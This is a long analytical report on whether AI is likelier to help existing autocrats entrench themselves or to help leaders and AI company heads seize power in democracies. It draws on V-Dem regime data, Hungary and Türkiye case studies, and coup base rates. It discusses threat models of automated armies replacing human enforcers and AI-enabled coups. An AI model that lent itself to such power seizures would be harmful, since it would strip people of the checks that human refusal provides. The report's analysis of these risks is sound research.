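# Entrenched autocrats or new seizures of power: which AI is likelier to bring about, and which would be worse

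## The two outcomes and why rulers have needed other people

Artificial intelligence could help existing autocrats stay in power or help someone seize power in a democracy. In the first case, an autocrat such as the president of Russia or the king of Saudi Arabia would acquire AI systems so capable that he no longer had to persuade his police and army to obey him. Street protests and palace plots would stop being a danger, so he and his chosen heirs could rule for as long as they liked, and their people would lose the chance to become free. In the second case, an elected president or the head of a company that builds AI would use the same kind of systems to take over a country that is a democracy today, and its people would lose the freedom they have. This report compares how likely AI is to bring about each outcome and how much harm each would do.

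The first outcome is entrenchment, in which an autocratic ruler or ruling group already in power becomes much harder to remove than it would have been without AI. A dictator who buys surveillance software and then rules for thirty years is not an example of this if he would have ruled just as long without the software.

The second is a seizure of power, in which a person or small group takes control of a state that it did not control before, or frees itself from the limits on the office it holds. One form is the coup, an illegal attempt by people inside the state, often soldiers, to remove the ruler. Another is the self-coup, in which a lawfully chosen leader illegally removes the limits on his or her own power. A recent case is President Kais Saïed's 2021 takeover in Tunisia, according to *Democracy Report 2026*, the yearly survey of the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University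 of Gothenburg (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). If the head of a company took over a government from outside, that would also be a seizure of power, though it would fit neither definition.

The term autocratization applies to both outcomes. It means a lasting decline in a country's democratic institutions, whether the country starts as a democracy or as an autocracy. V-Dem's researchers record an episode when a country's score for electoral democracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, starts to fall by about 0.01 in a year and eventually falls by at least 0.1 in total. They found 44 countries in such an episode in 2025. That number doesn't measure either outcome separately, because it includes both democracies that are losing their safeguards and autocracies that are growing harsher. It also leaves out thoroughly entrenched rulers, because their countries' scores are no longer falling. Russia and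 Türkiye are no longer among the 44 because, as Nord and colleagues point out, autocratization there ended in stable autocratic regimes.

### What soldiers, officials and workers can withhold

Autocrats and would-be usurpers face the same obstacle, because a state runs on the work of other people. Stead and Hobbs observe in their 2026 essay *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have had to rely on a ruling coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom could mount a challenge. Rulers also need large numbers of ordinary people to work, serve in the armed forces and cooperate with the law. These people individually have little power, but the ruler's need for them gives them some say in how the state treats them.

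The paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), on how AI could erode human influence without any single dramatic takeover, describes how this works in the security forces. Soldiers and police can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do, so it cannot antagonise them too much or do too much harm to the population they come from. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole units. Outside the security forces, most tax collection and public order depend on people complying without being forced. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police.

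The same check protects democracies. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, some commanders refused their orders. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues that these refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Officials can also block an unlawful instruction by carrying it out so slowly that it never takes effect.

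The check is still unreliable, because a ruler needs only enough soldiers, not all of them, and plenty of dictators have found enough. But governments that partly escaped dependence on their populations provide some historical evidence that this dependence matters. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government lives on oil revenue or other income from abroad and so has little need to tax. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, citizens of such states engage less in politics, and the government can spend its income on keeping the elites and the military loyal. This example supports the claim about taxes better than the claim about armies, because rulers with oil money had little need for taxpayers but still had to pay soldiers, who could turn on them. No ruler has ever done without human enforcers altogether, so any account of what would happen if one could is an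 extrapolation.

AI could weaken this dependence for both kinds of ruler. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds an automated army and police force that obey him completely and suppress uprisings. It also lists automated militaries as one factor that could make coups more likely. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) applies the same reasoning to established democracies, where a head of state or company leader with loyal machines would need few or no human supporters.

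An autocrat needs people who already obey him to keep obeying, while a plotter in a democracy needs people who obey someone else to switch sides, and has to approach them in secret, knowing that any of them may reveal the plot. Replacing a soldier with a machine therefore helps the plotter more. But the autocrat can get the machines more easily, because he can buy and deploy them openly under laws he writes himself. The machines that protect him from his people could also make him more vulnerable to a coup by his inner circle. If whoever holds the passwords controls an automated army, a dictator's security chief might find it easier to depose him than before.

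Much also depends on whom the AI systems obey. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not form independent power bases or defy authority out of conviction, as human officials can. Designers could make military and government systems refuse illegal orders, and Forethought expects democracies to face real pressure to have them built this way. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons can leave room for the kind of human disobedience that has reduced risk in the past. Somebody will at least put that question to the defence ministry in a country with independent courts and a hostile press, but it is hard to see who would do so in an autocracy.

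A ruler who replaces his soldiers with AI would still depend on other people. He needs frontier AI, the most capable systems available, which a few firms build, mostly in the United States. He also needs compute, the specialised chips and data centres that AI runs on. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. For most autocrats, automation would therefore replace some dependence on their own subjects with dependence on foreign suppliers. A president or company head in the United States would have most of those suppliers in their own country.

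### Two stages of AI

Arguments about AI and political power often conflate two levels of technology. At the first level, AI helps human enforcers with surveillance, censorship and persuasion, but people still make the arrests. At the second, AI replaces soldiers and officials, so a ruler can act without them.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, describes dangers from both stages. Amodei writes about surveillance systems that could read a country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, and propaganda systems that get to know people over years and shape their opinions. In their present forms, both belong to the first stage. A list of dissidents still needs police to act on it, and some of them may have relatives on the list. His other great worry, swarms of fully autonomous armed drones,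 belongs to the second stage. His main fear about them is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Amodei argues that autocracies today can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders are willing to be, and that this limit would disappear.

First-stage AI can still reduce the number of people a ruler or plotter needs. If software does the watching, a secret police force can cover the same city with fewer officers and choose the most loyal ones. AI may help attackers in a similar way. A forum post of May 2026, *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, considers Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws on its own, and argues that such models shrink the smallest coalition able to cause targeted political disruption. That seems right,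 but a plotter who disrupts a state's computer networks at a critical moment still needs people to govern the state afterwards.

In late 2026 only the first stage exists. The Chinese government uses AI-based surveillance, including in its repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the country's west. Among democracies, Forethought's 2026 piece cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid on the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and to help with targeting in its fighting with Iran. In each of these cases people were still involved and could in principle have refused. Amodei wrote in January that the drone warfare in Ukraine was "not fully autonomous yet", and Forethought still treats the replacement of soldiers and bureaucrats as something to prepare for. Little preparation has been done so far. In the United States only a Defense Department directive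 governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time.

Experience so far, whether from Chinese surveillance or American targeting, is therefore evidence about the first stage, while the most alarming predictions on both sides of the comparison concern the second. Today's autocrats still worry about their generals, but that is little evidence of what will happen once they can do without them. Likewise, an argument that assumes robot armies is no help in explaining why a regime survived last year.

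### The world's starting position

How many people stand to lose from each outcome depends on what kind of regime they live under now. V-Dem sorts countries into four regime types, two autocratic and two democratic. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025.

| Regime type | What defines it | Countries | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty election for the chief executive or the legislature | 35 | 28% |
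| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for both, but not free and fair, or without the freedoms that give them meaning | 57 | 46% |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with freedom of expression and association | 56 | 19% |
| Liberal democracy | All of that, plus equality before the law and a legislature and courts that restrain the executive | 31 | 7% |

About six billion people, 74% of the world's population, live in autocracies, and 7% live in liberal democracies. The autocracies in the first outcome are either closed or electoral. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are closed autocracies. Russia and Iran hold multiparty elections of a sort and count as electoral autocracies, though V-Dem marks Iran as a borderline case that might belong in the closed group. Some electoral autocracies are competitive authoritarian regimes,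 where the opposition can win despite heavy disadvantages.

The classification starts from expert judgement. As Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* explains, V-Dem draws on more than 4,000 experts, mostly academics and people from the media and civil society, with an average of five for each topic in each country. They answer specific questions, such as how much fraud an election involved, on scales with a written description for each step. They also rate hypothetical countries, which shows V-Dem how strictly each one marks. A statistical model combines the answers into a best estimate with upper and lower bounds.

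Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018) use these scores to classify regimes in *Regimes of the World (RoW)*. A country counts as a democracy if it scores above 2, on scales from 0 to 4, for both multiparty elections and free and fair elections, and above 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index. That index draws on 41 indicators. Half of it is a weighted average of its components and half is their product, so a very low score on one component pulls down the whole index. A liberal democracy must also score above 0.8 on an index of legal rights and checks on the executive, and above 3 for both access to justice and transparent enforcement of the law. An autocracy is closed if it scores 1 or less for multiparty elections to either the executive or the legislature.

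Because the scores are uncertain, using sharp cutoffs to classify countries makes some of the results arbitrary. Taking the margins of error into account, Nord and colleagues put the number of democracies anywhere from 74 to 95 and the number of autocracies from 84 to 105. The population figures depend heavily on India, which V-Dem counts as an electoral autocracy. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022), updated in April 2026, notes that another dataset, the Lexical Index, still classes India as a democracy. Counting India's 1.4 billion people as living in a democracy would cut the autocracies' share of the world's population from 74% to roughly 57%, which is still a majority. The other leading measures also find that Indian democracy has declined.

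The United States matters most for the second outcome because most frontier AI firms are there. In 2025 it lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. Its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive and civil rights, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. V-Dem puts the drop in the last year alone at 24%, which moved the country from 20th to 51st of 179. The steepest fall was in the power of Congress to restrain the president. V-Dem marks the American classification as uncertain, because the country could still be a liberal democracy within the margin of error. The fall could also turn out to be larger, because V-Dem rates elections only in the years they are held, so the 2025 score still uses the rating of the 2024 election. The next edition of the data, due in March 2027, will include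 the midterm elections of November 2026.

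## Deciding what counts as entrenchment and what counts as seizure

An elected leader who captures the courts and the election commission entrenches the power he already has and also seizes power he never had, often with the same law. Any count of entrenchments and seizures therefore depends heavily on how it classifies such leaders.

To classify most cases, it is enough to know what kind of regime the country had when the change began and whether the same ruler was in charge at the end. Nord and colleagues record recent examples of all four combinations.

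| | Same ruler at the end | New ruler at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy at the start | Tunisia, 2021: President Saïed removes the limits on his own office | Niger, 2023: soldiers overthrow the elected president |
| Autocracy at the start | Kuwait, 2024: the emir dissolves the National Assembly and suspends it indefinitely | Gabon, 2023: soldiers overthrow President Ali Bongo and their general takes his place |

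The coup in Niger was a seizure of power by any definition. Kuwait's emir is the clearest example of an autocrat tightening his hold, but the National Assembly had limited his power, so dissolving it also fits the definition of a seizure. In Gabon, General Brice Oligui Nguema seized power from a family that had ruled since 1967. No democracy fell, so a tally of coups that includes Gabon is poor evidence that democracies are in danger. V-Dem's researchers even list Gabon among the better news of 2025, because the first election since the coup brought the country's democracy score back close to its earlier, low level.

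Cases like Tunisia's, where an elected leader stays in office while the regime changes, are the hardest to classify, and they are common. *Succession*, a study of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Türkiye, observes that the current wave of autocratization has come less through coups and sudden breakdowns than through a gradual decline in institutions and liberties. When the decline is gradual, there is no obvious date when a leader stops seizing power and starts holding on to it.

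### Elections that are real but unfair

*Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2010) describes the kind of regime such leaders tend to build, in which competition is "real but unfair". Levitsky and Way start from a "procedural minimum" for democracy with four parts: free, fair and competitive elections; a vote for every adult; broad civil liberties; and no unelected body, such as an army or a royal court, that can overrule the elected government. They add a reasonably level playing field between government and opposition. A regime is competitive authoritarian if elections are still the main way to win power but the incumbent abuses the state enough to gain a large advantage, by manipulating the vote, violating civil liberties or tilting the field. Tilting the field usually means that the ruling party has far more money and airtime than its opponents and can count on friendly courts.

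Competitive authoritarianism differs from democracy by degree, since every incumbent has some advantage. The distinction from full autocracy is sharper, because under full autocracy the opposition has no legal route to executive power. Russia holds elections with several candidates, but the state jails, exiles or disqualifies anyone who might win, so it is fully authoritarian by Levitsky and Way's criteria. V-Dem classifies both Russia and Hungary under Viktor Orbán as electoral autocracies. That shared label doesn't show whether voters can still remove the ruler, which is the most important difference for studying entrenchment.

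An elected incumbent who builds such a regime is seizing power and entrenching himself at once. Suppose a prime minister fills the election commission with loyalists. This is a seizure because it frees him from a limit on his office. It also makes him harder to vote out, and whether that counts as entrenchment depends only on whether the country has already stopped being a democracy.

Christopher Carothers finds in the *Journal of Democracy* that most of these regimes have been strikingly unstable, and that their half-democratic institutions have often helped to bring them down. Levitsky and Way (2020) report in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* that such regimes have also spread to countries with fairly strong democratic traditions, including Hungary.

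### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, when V-Dem still rated Hungary a liberal democracy. That was enough to rewrite the constitution, and Fidesz promptly did so. Over the following years the government removed checks on its own power, interfered with elections and restricted the press. By 2025 Hungary had lost 0.45 points on the Liberal Democracy Index, the largest fall among the 44 countries that V-Dem counted as autocratizing.

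In November 2025 Kaufman (2025) wrote that democracy had "collapsed entirely" in Hungary, as in Venezuela and Türkiye. Five months later, on 12 April 2026, Orbán's Fidesz lost an election to Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, by 38% of the vote to 54%. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*, points out that this was nearly a mirror image of 2022, when Fidesz took 54%. The electoral system, which Orbán had kept, gives the winner a large bonus, so 54% of the vote gave Fidesz 67.8% of the seats in 2022 and Tisza 70% in 2026. Turnout rose from 69.6% to 79%.

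Kaufman may still have been right. Under competitive authoritarianism, a country is no longer a democracy but voters can still remove the government, so saying that a democracy has "collapsed" does not mean the change is permanent.

Parliament elected Magyar prime minister on 9 May. Orbán chose not to take up his seat. In June the new majority limited prime ministers to eight years in office and applied the limit retroactively, which in practice bars Orbán from returning, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) from the Warsaw research centre OSW. In July Tisza, which holds 141 of the 199 seats, set age limits for constitutional judges and restricted how long members of parliament may serve (n-tv, *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental*, 2026). Days later President Tamás Sulyok signed an amendment ending his own term (Euronews, *Hungarian president signs constitutional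 amendment ending own mandate*, 2026). Sadurski thinks Magyar is using Fidesz's own methods against it and that it is too early to tell whether this is good for Hungarian democracy.

One way to date when Orbán's seizure of power became entrenchment is to find his first illegal act. This test fits Hungary badly, because Orbán had the votes to make most of what he wanted legal. The best candidate is probably his decision to force judges to retire at 62 instead of 70, which the European Union's Court of Justice ruled unlawful in November 2012. It is also hard to tell Orbán from Magyar by their methods alone, since both used a two-thirds majority, won with little more than half the vote, to change the rules on who may hold office. One difference is that Magyar's eight-year limit also applies to him.

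A second test is to find the last election that the incumbent could have lost. After the 2022 landslide in Hungary, an observer could reasonably have placed that election in 2018 or earlier, but would have been wrong, because the incumbent could still lose a later one. This test fits what people mean by entrenchment better than any other, but nobody can apply it with confidence until long afterwards.

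The third test is V-Dem's reclassification, which dates the change to 2018. The European Parliament reached the same conclusion only in September 2022, when it declared Hungary a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy" with 81% of voting members in favour, as the magazine Geographical reported.

### Türkiye before and after the 2016 coup attempt

Erdoğan's party has governed Türkiye since 2002, and he had begun to concentrate power well before soldiers tried to overthrow him in July 2016. *A Long Battle* (Somer 2025) argues that Erdoğan took the country from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy mainly by capturing parliament, which passed laws that eroded democracy and made his rule look legal. Where state institutions or civil society resisted, he also used outright executive power grabs. The BTI, a German index of political and economic change, dates the reversal of reform to 2011.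 In August 2014 Erdoğan became the first directly elected president, and he made the formerly symbolic office the centre of government.

Erdoğan called the failed coup of 2016 "a gift from God", according to the BTI. A state of emergency and mass purges followed, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that monitors democracy. A referendum in April 2017 then abolished the office of prime minister and gave its powers to the president. The soldiers' attempt to seize power therefore helped an elected incumbent complete a different kind of seizure. A count of coups alone would list Türkiye in 2016 as a failure and leave out the incumbent's seizure.

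Turkey kept holding elections, and they were close. In 2023 the main opposition parties united behind joint candidates, as scholars advise oppositions in such regimes to do, and Erdoğan still won the presidential runoff with 52.16%. Stockholm University's *Turkey’s 2023 Elections* asks whether the opposition could have won under any circumstances. The narrow margin suggests that it could have. We don't know whether Erdoğan would have left office if he had lost, as we now do for Orbán.

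In March 2025 police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and the opposition's strongest potential presidential candidate. The day before, Istanbul University had cancelled his degree, and presidential candidates must have one. A court jailed him to await trial on corruption charges, which he denies, and his party nominated him for president anyway. He had beaten President Erdoğan's party in Istanbul in 2019 and 2024. In 2019 the authorities annulled his first win, and he won the rerun by a larger margin. Until the arrest, Erdoğan had mostly tilted elections in his favour. If the courts keep İmamoğlu off the ballot, Erdoğan will in effect be choosing his opponent, and Türkiye will have moved a long way towards a regime like Russia's. According to The Political Quarterly, regimes usually lose their competitiveness in small steps over successive elections, and rarely through explicit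 changes to election law.

| Test of when seizure became entrenchment | Hungary | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|
| First illegal act | Around 2012, if the judges' retirement counts | 2017 or 2018, though some critics would start earlier |
| Last election the incumbent could have lost | Never reached, since Orbán lost in 2026 | Possibly 2023; the next presidential election may settle it |
| V-Dem's reclassification as an autocracy | 2018 | Around 2013 or 2014 |

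The Turkish entry for the first illegal act is based on two events. During the 2017 referendum, the electoral board accepted ballots without the legally required official stamp. From late 2018, Erdoğan's government ignored calls from the European Court of Human Rights to release jailed opponents. V-Dem had stopped counting Türkiye as a democracy before both events. In Hungary, by contrast, the disputed act came about six years before V-Dem reclassified the country.

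Even experts who agree that Türkiye is an autocracy differ about how far it has gone. Seda Gürkan, who wrote the BTI's country report, calls it a "moderate autocracy" in a 2024 Leiden University article. V-Dem's researchers regard the regime as stable, but *Succession* argues that the eventual choice of Erdoğan's successor will decide whether the regime survives. A ruler can entrench himself without entrenching his party, and only a successful handover would show that Erdoğan has done both.

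### Who gains from ready-made surveillance

Where the line falls also affects arguments about AI. In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a June 2026 piece for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Carrozza, Bruni and four colleagues argue that AI offers aspiring autocracies a shortcut but gives consolidated ones no decisive new weapon. They start from China, which has perhaps the most advanced surveillance of any state. The government tracks faces and phones and filters social media in real time, yet protests over wages, land and local corruption continue, and in 2022 demonstrations against the pandemic lockdowns grew into open criticism of the national leadership. China also built its system over decades, on top of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations that already watched people. A government without any of that can now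 buy the main components as a package.

The Chinese half of the argument is weaker than it appears. Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, which records a continuing rise in protests. But Freedom House, an American democracy organisation, started the monitor only in 2022, so it can't be used to compare protest before and after the cameras went up. No one can observe how much protest there would have been without the cameras either, and the researchers concede that surveillance may be suppressing some of it. More importantly, protest is a poor measure of entrenchment. A villager who blocks a road over unpaid compensation doesn't threaten the Communist Party's rule, and a regime can tolerate thousands of such protests while becoming harder to remove.

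Carrozza and colleagues name Myanmar's military junta as an authoritarian customer, and Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia as democratic or semi-democratic governments that want facial recognition and similar systems, but they report no measured effect on politics in any of the four. V-Dem's data for 2025 classify the Philippines and Indonesia as electoral autocracies, though Indonesia is a borderline case, and Myanmar as a closed autocracy. Sri Lanka is the only democracy of the four, and it is becoming more democratic. The examples are therefore weak evidence about seizures of power in democracies. At most they suggest that surveillance helps autocrats with a weak hold on power more than those with a strong one, but both of those are cases of entrenchment.

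If Chinese control depends on a dense network of human informants, though, a government that buys the cameras without the network should get much less control than China has. The cameras may still be worth having, because a police force that starts with almost nothing can gain more from its first working system than China gains from another upgrade. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The more convincing argument is that the system outlasts the government that bought it. Once facial recognition is linked to a national identity database, it is difficult to remove, so a democracy that buys it to catch thieves also equips any later president who wants to stay in power permanently.

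By contrast, a pilot index of countries' vulnerability to AI-amplified democratic backsliding seems to put autocracies at greatest risk. It scores 27 countries, from 86.2 for Denmark, the least vulnerable, to 28.6 for China. The ten best scores all belong to liberal democracies. Each score averages five "drivers": economic inequality, the information environment, splits among elites, the state's capacity to regulate AI, and polarization.

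The ranking largely results from how the index was designed. Only 29 of the indicators concern AI, while 88 measure the general health of a country's democracy. The designers included those 88 so that, of two countries with equally capable AI, the more authoritarian would get the worse score. As a result, China would score badly even if AI made no difference to its politics. The designers based this choice on a colleague's unpublished case studies, which suggested that even modest AI is dangerous where power is already concentrated. That may be true, but the index is built on that assumption and so can't be evidence for it.

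The index also blends the two outcomes, since it counts both a democracy's slide into autocracy and an autocracy's consolidation as the harm. Individual ranks are fragile too. New Zealand drops from 10th to 19th if the five drivers are combined with a geometric mean, which gives more weight to a single weak score than an ordinary average does. The index also omits the use of AI inside the executive branch, as its designers acknowledge. This is the most serious gap for a comparison with seizures of power, because such use could let a president do without officials who might refuse an order.

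### A rule for sorting the cases

From here on, this report classifies each case by the regime the country had when the change began. If V-Dem rated the country a democracy and a person or small group then ended that democracy, the case is a seizure of power, even if the ruler was already in office or no court would call the steps illegal. The seizure is complete in the year V-Dem reclassifies the country as an autocracy. Anything the ruler does after that to become harder to remove is entrenchment, as are similar moves by rulers of countries that were autocracies all along. A coup that replaces one autocrat with another is also a seizure of power, but this report counts it separately and doesn't include it in the danger to democracies.

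By this rule, Orbán seized power between 2010 and 2018, then tried to entrench himself and failed. İmamoğlu's arrest counts as entrenchment because Türkiye had stopped being a democracy a decade earlier. For future cases, the starting point is V-Dem's list for the end of 2025. If an American president ended democracy by using AI to escape the control of Congress and the courts, that would be a seizure of power, but the same act by an Indian prime minister would be entrenchment because V-Dem already classes India as an autocracy. This will seem odd to anyone who still considers India a democracy.

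Other rules give very different totals. Of the 44 countries that Nord and colleagues found autocratizing in 2025, 28 were democracies when the decline began and 16 were already autocracies. Classifying them by their current regime instead gives 13 democracies and 31 autocracies, because 15 of the 28 democracies have since broken down. The same data can therefore be used to argue that the main problem is democracies under attack or that it is autocracies getting worse.

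Both pairs of figures count seizures and entrenchments imperfectly. Peru is among the 28, but it has had seven presidents since its decline began in 2021, and some scholars blame its congress rather than any one ruler. Afghanistan and Myanmar are among the 16, but they belong in the separate column because a new group took power by force in each country in 2021. A rule that required an illegal act would probably exclude much of what Orbán did. If the rule required a new ruler instead, it would exclude both Orbán and Saïed but still include the soldiers in Niger.

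The totals also depend on V-Dem's cutoffs, which four of the project's five principal investigators call arbitrary in a commentary printed with the 2026 report. Mexico and Indonesia crossed into autocracy in 2024, but both are still close enough to the cutoff that V-Dem marks them as possible democracies. Counting them as democracies would cut the number of completed breakdowns from 15 to 13.

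## Finding how often autocracies end and democracies are overthrown

Before AI mattered, an autocratic regime had about a one-in-twenty chance of falling each year, and a democracy had about a one-in-fifty chance of breaking down. Any estimate of AI's effect has to start from these base rates, the rates at which an event has happened in comparable cases. Both figures are averages over very different countries. Monarchies have fallen far less often than military juntas, and rich, long-established democracies have hardly ever fallen.

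### How long autocratic regimes last

In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) list the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules, often unwritten, about who can become leader and whose interests influence policy. One autocracy can therefore replace another with no democracy in between. In 1971, for example, General Idi Amin overthrew Uganda's civilian president, Milton Obote, ending one autocratic regime and starting another.

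Of the 280 regimes, 226 had ended by 2010 and 54 were still in power. The data cover 4,587 country-years (one country observed for one year). Dividing 226 by 4,587 gives a hazard rate of 4.9%, which is the chance that a regime in power at the start of a year falls during that year. At that rate, about 40% of regimes fall within a decade.

How often autocracies end depends greatly on who holds power. Royal families lost control of their countries in about 2% of years, while regimes run by a group of senior officers fell in about 13%. Regimes run by a ruling party typically lasted around 23 years, which implies that roughly 3% ended each year. Military regimes and personal dictatorships, in which one man controls policy and appointments, together had a median life of eight years. That implies a rate of 8% or 9% a year, and somewhat less for personal dictatorships alone.

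The figure for monarchies comes from only 19 cases, of which 12 collapsed. The overall rate is also probably too high for today's autocracies, because military regimes, the least stable type, have become rare. They made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but have since fallen below 10%, according to Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*.

### When the ruler falls but the regime survives

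Confusing the fall of a ruler with the fall of his regime leads to large errors. After Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over and the regime survived. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime. Roughly 10% of rulers lost office each year, about twice the rate at which regimes fell. In monarchies the figures were about 5% for rulers and 2% for regimes, since a royal family can depose a king and keep the throne.

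Using rulers' time in office to measure how long regimes last makes autocracies look about half as durable as they are, while counting only transitions to democracy makes them look about twice as durable. The difference between rulers and regimes also matters for claims about AI, because a system that protected a king from being overthrown by his relatives would make kings fall less often but might do nothing to make monarchies last longer.

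More than half of the autocracies that fell gave way to another autocracy, so the chance that an autocracy would become a democracy in a given year was a little under 2.5%. The odds improved after the Cold War. Between 1990 and 2010, about two in three fallen party regimes and half of fallen personal dictatorships gave way to democracy.

How a regime fell made an even bigger difference. Fewer than one in five regimes brought down by coups, uprisings, insurgents or invasions gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through an election or a change of rules by insiders. Geddes and colleagues warn that the conditions that lead to a violent ending may also make democracy harder to build, so force itself may not be the cause. The Arab Spring fits the pattern. Based on regime type alone, two or three of the four regimes that fell in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and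 Yemen would have been expected to give way to democracy. Only Tunisia's did, and President Saïed ended that democracy in 2021.

Monarchies have been the least likely of all autocracies to become democracies when they end. They ended in eight countries after 1945, and only Nepal became a democracy. Judging by these cases, a Gulf monarchy that survives with AI's help would otherwise most likely have been replaced by another autocracy.

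Personal dictators also have unusually strong reasons to pay for anything that might keep them in office. About 69% of them were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing office, compared with 37% of leaders of party regimes. Even when democracy followed, only 36% of personal dictators escaped these fates, compared with 80% of party-regime leaders.

### Who removes dictators

Most dictators who lose power unlawfully lose it to people who work for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik studied the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process such as an election or hereditary succession. He could clearly establish what had happened in 303 of these cases.

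| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, even if no soldier took part, so his figure includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Popular uprisings and public pressure together account for about a fifth of the cases. A surveillance system that only stopped crowds would have left most of these dictators exposed to the people who removed them.

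The table shows how dictators fell, but not how often, and it leaves out those who died peacefully in office. Svolik argues that a few rulers gain so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them. Such rulers usually leave office for reasons other than removal by their allies. Joseph Stalin died of a stroke, foreign troops removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising toppled Muammar Gaddafi. Without AI, these men achieved much of what people fear AI will give to others, though none made his position permanent.

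Coups have accounted for a smaller share of autocrats' exits from power since the Cold War, which Lawfare attributes partly to the decline of military regimes, where a coup works almost like a vote of no confidence. Between 2010 and 2012, a quarter of all autocrats who left office did so during a mass revolt, according to *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath*. That figure is probably unusually high because those years include the Arab Spring.

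### Why survival says little about AI

Suppose that six monarchies install AI surveillance and all six survive the next ten years. If monarchies end at the historical rate of 2% a year, and their fates are independent, the chance of all six surviving is 30%. If AI halved the rate to 1%, the chance would be 55%. This outcome is therefore less than twice as likely if AI halved the rate as it is if AI had no effect.

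The same record would be more impressive in a military regime, because if 13% of such regimes end each year, only about a quarter last ten years. Even then, a researcher would need to compare juntas that bought the technology with similar ones that didn't, because richer and better organised juntas are probably likelier both to buy it and to survive.

### Coups and self-coups in democracies

Powell and Thyne maintain a widely used list of coups, which counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Essex, uses their data to count 245 leaders removed by coups between 1950 and 2024. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* counts 443 successful coups between 1945 and 2023. Powell and Thyne's list is still provisional, as they added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced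 substantial revisions to come.

Nearly three-quarters of coup attempts since 1946 took place in dictatorships. If the same was true of the 245 successful coups, a little over 60 of them overthrew democracies. If the world had about 60 democracies on average over the period, coups overthrew around 1.4% of them a year. Using the Cline Center's total would raise the figure to nearly 2.5%. Both rates are probably too high for the present, since many of the coups took place during the Cold War.

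Since then, self-coups have become the leading cause of democratic breakdown, according to John Chin and Joe Wright, who helped build the Colpus dataset of coups. Writing in Asia Times in December 2024, they counted 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the past decade. More than four in five succeeded, compared with half of ordinary coup attempts. One likely reason is that leaders mostly try when they expect to win. Most failures came when military and party elites deserted the leader.

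If we again assume 60 democracies, successful self-coups have ended or damaged about 0.8% of democracies a year since 1945. Over the past decade, when there were about 90 democracies, the rate was closer to 1.4%.

These figures leave out leaders who take over by legal means, as Orbán largely did. Chin and Wright exclude President Evo Morales of Bolivia because the country's courts let him escape term limits in 2017. Broader definitions give much larger totals. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) finds 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, plus 90 incidents that didn't fully meet its criteria. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) also includes slower expansions of power and counts 495 events between 1918 and 2019, involving 279 leaders in 132 countries. That count covers autocracies as well as democracies, so many of its cases are entrenchment, and dividing 495 by the number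 of democracies would greatly exaggerate the danger to them.

### Breakdown and recovery

V-Dem's data on autocratization avoid some of these problems because they record a democracy's decline regardless of the method. *How democracies prevail* (2021) found 59 episodes of sustained and substantial decline in democracies since the end of the Cold War. With about 90 democracies in the world, that means a little over 2% began such a decline each year.

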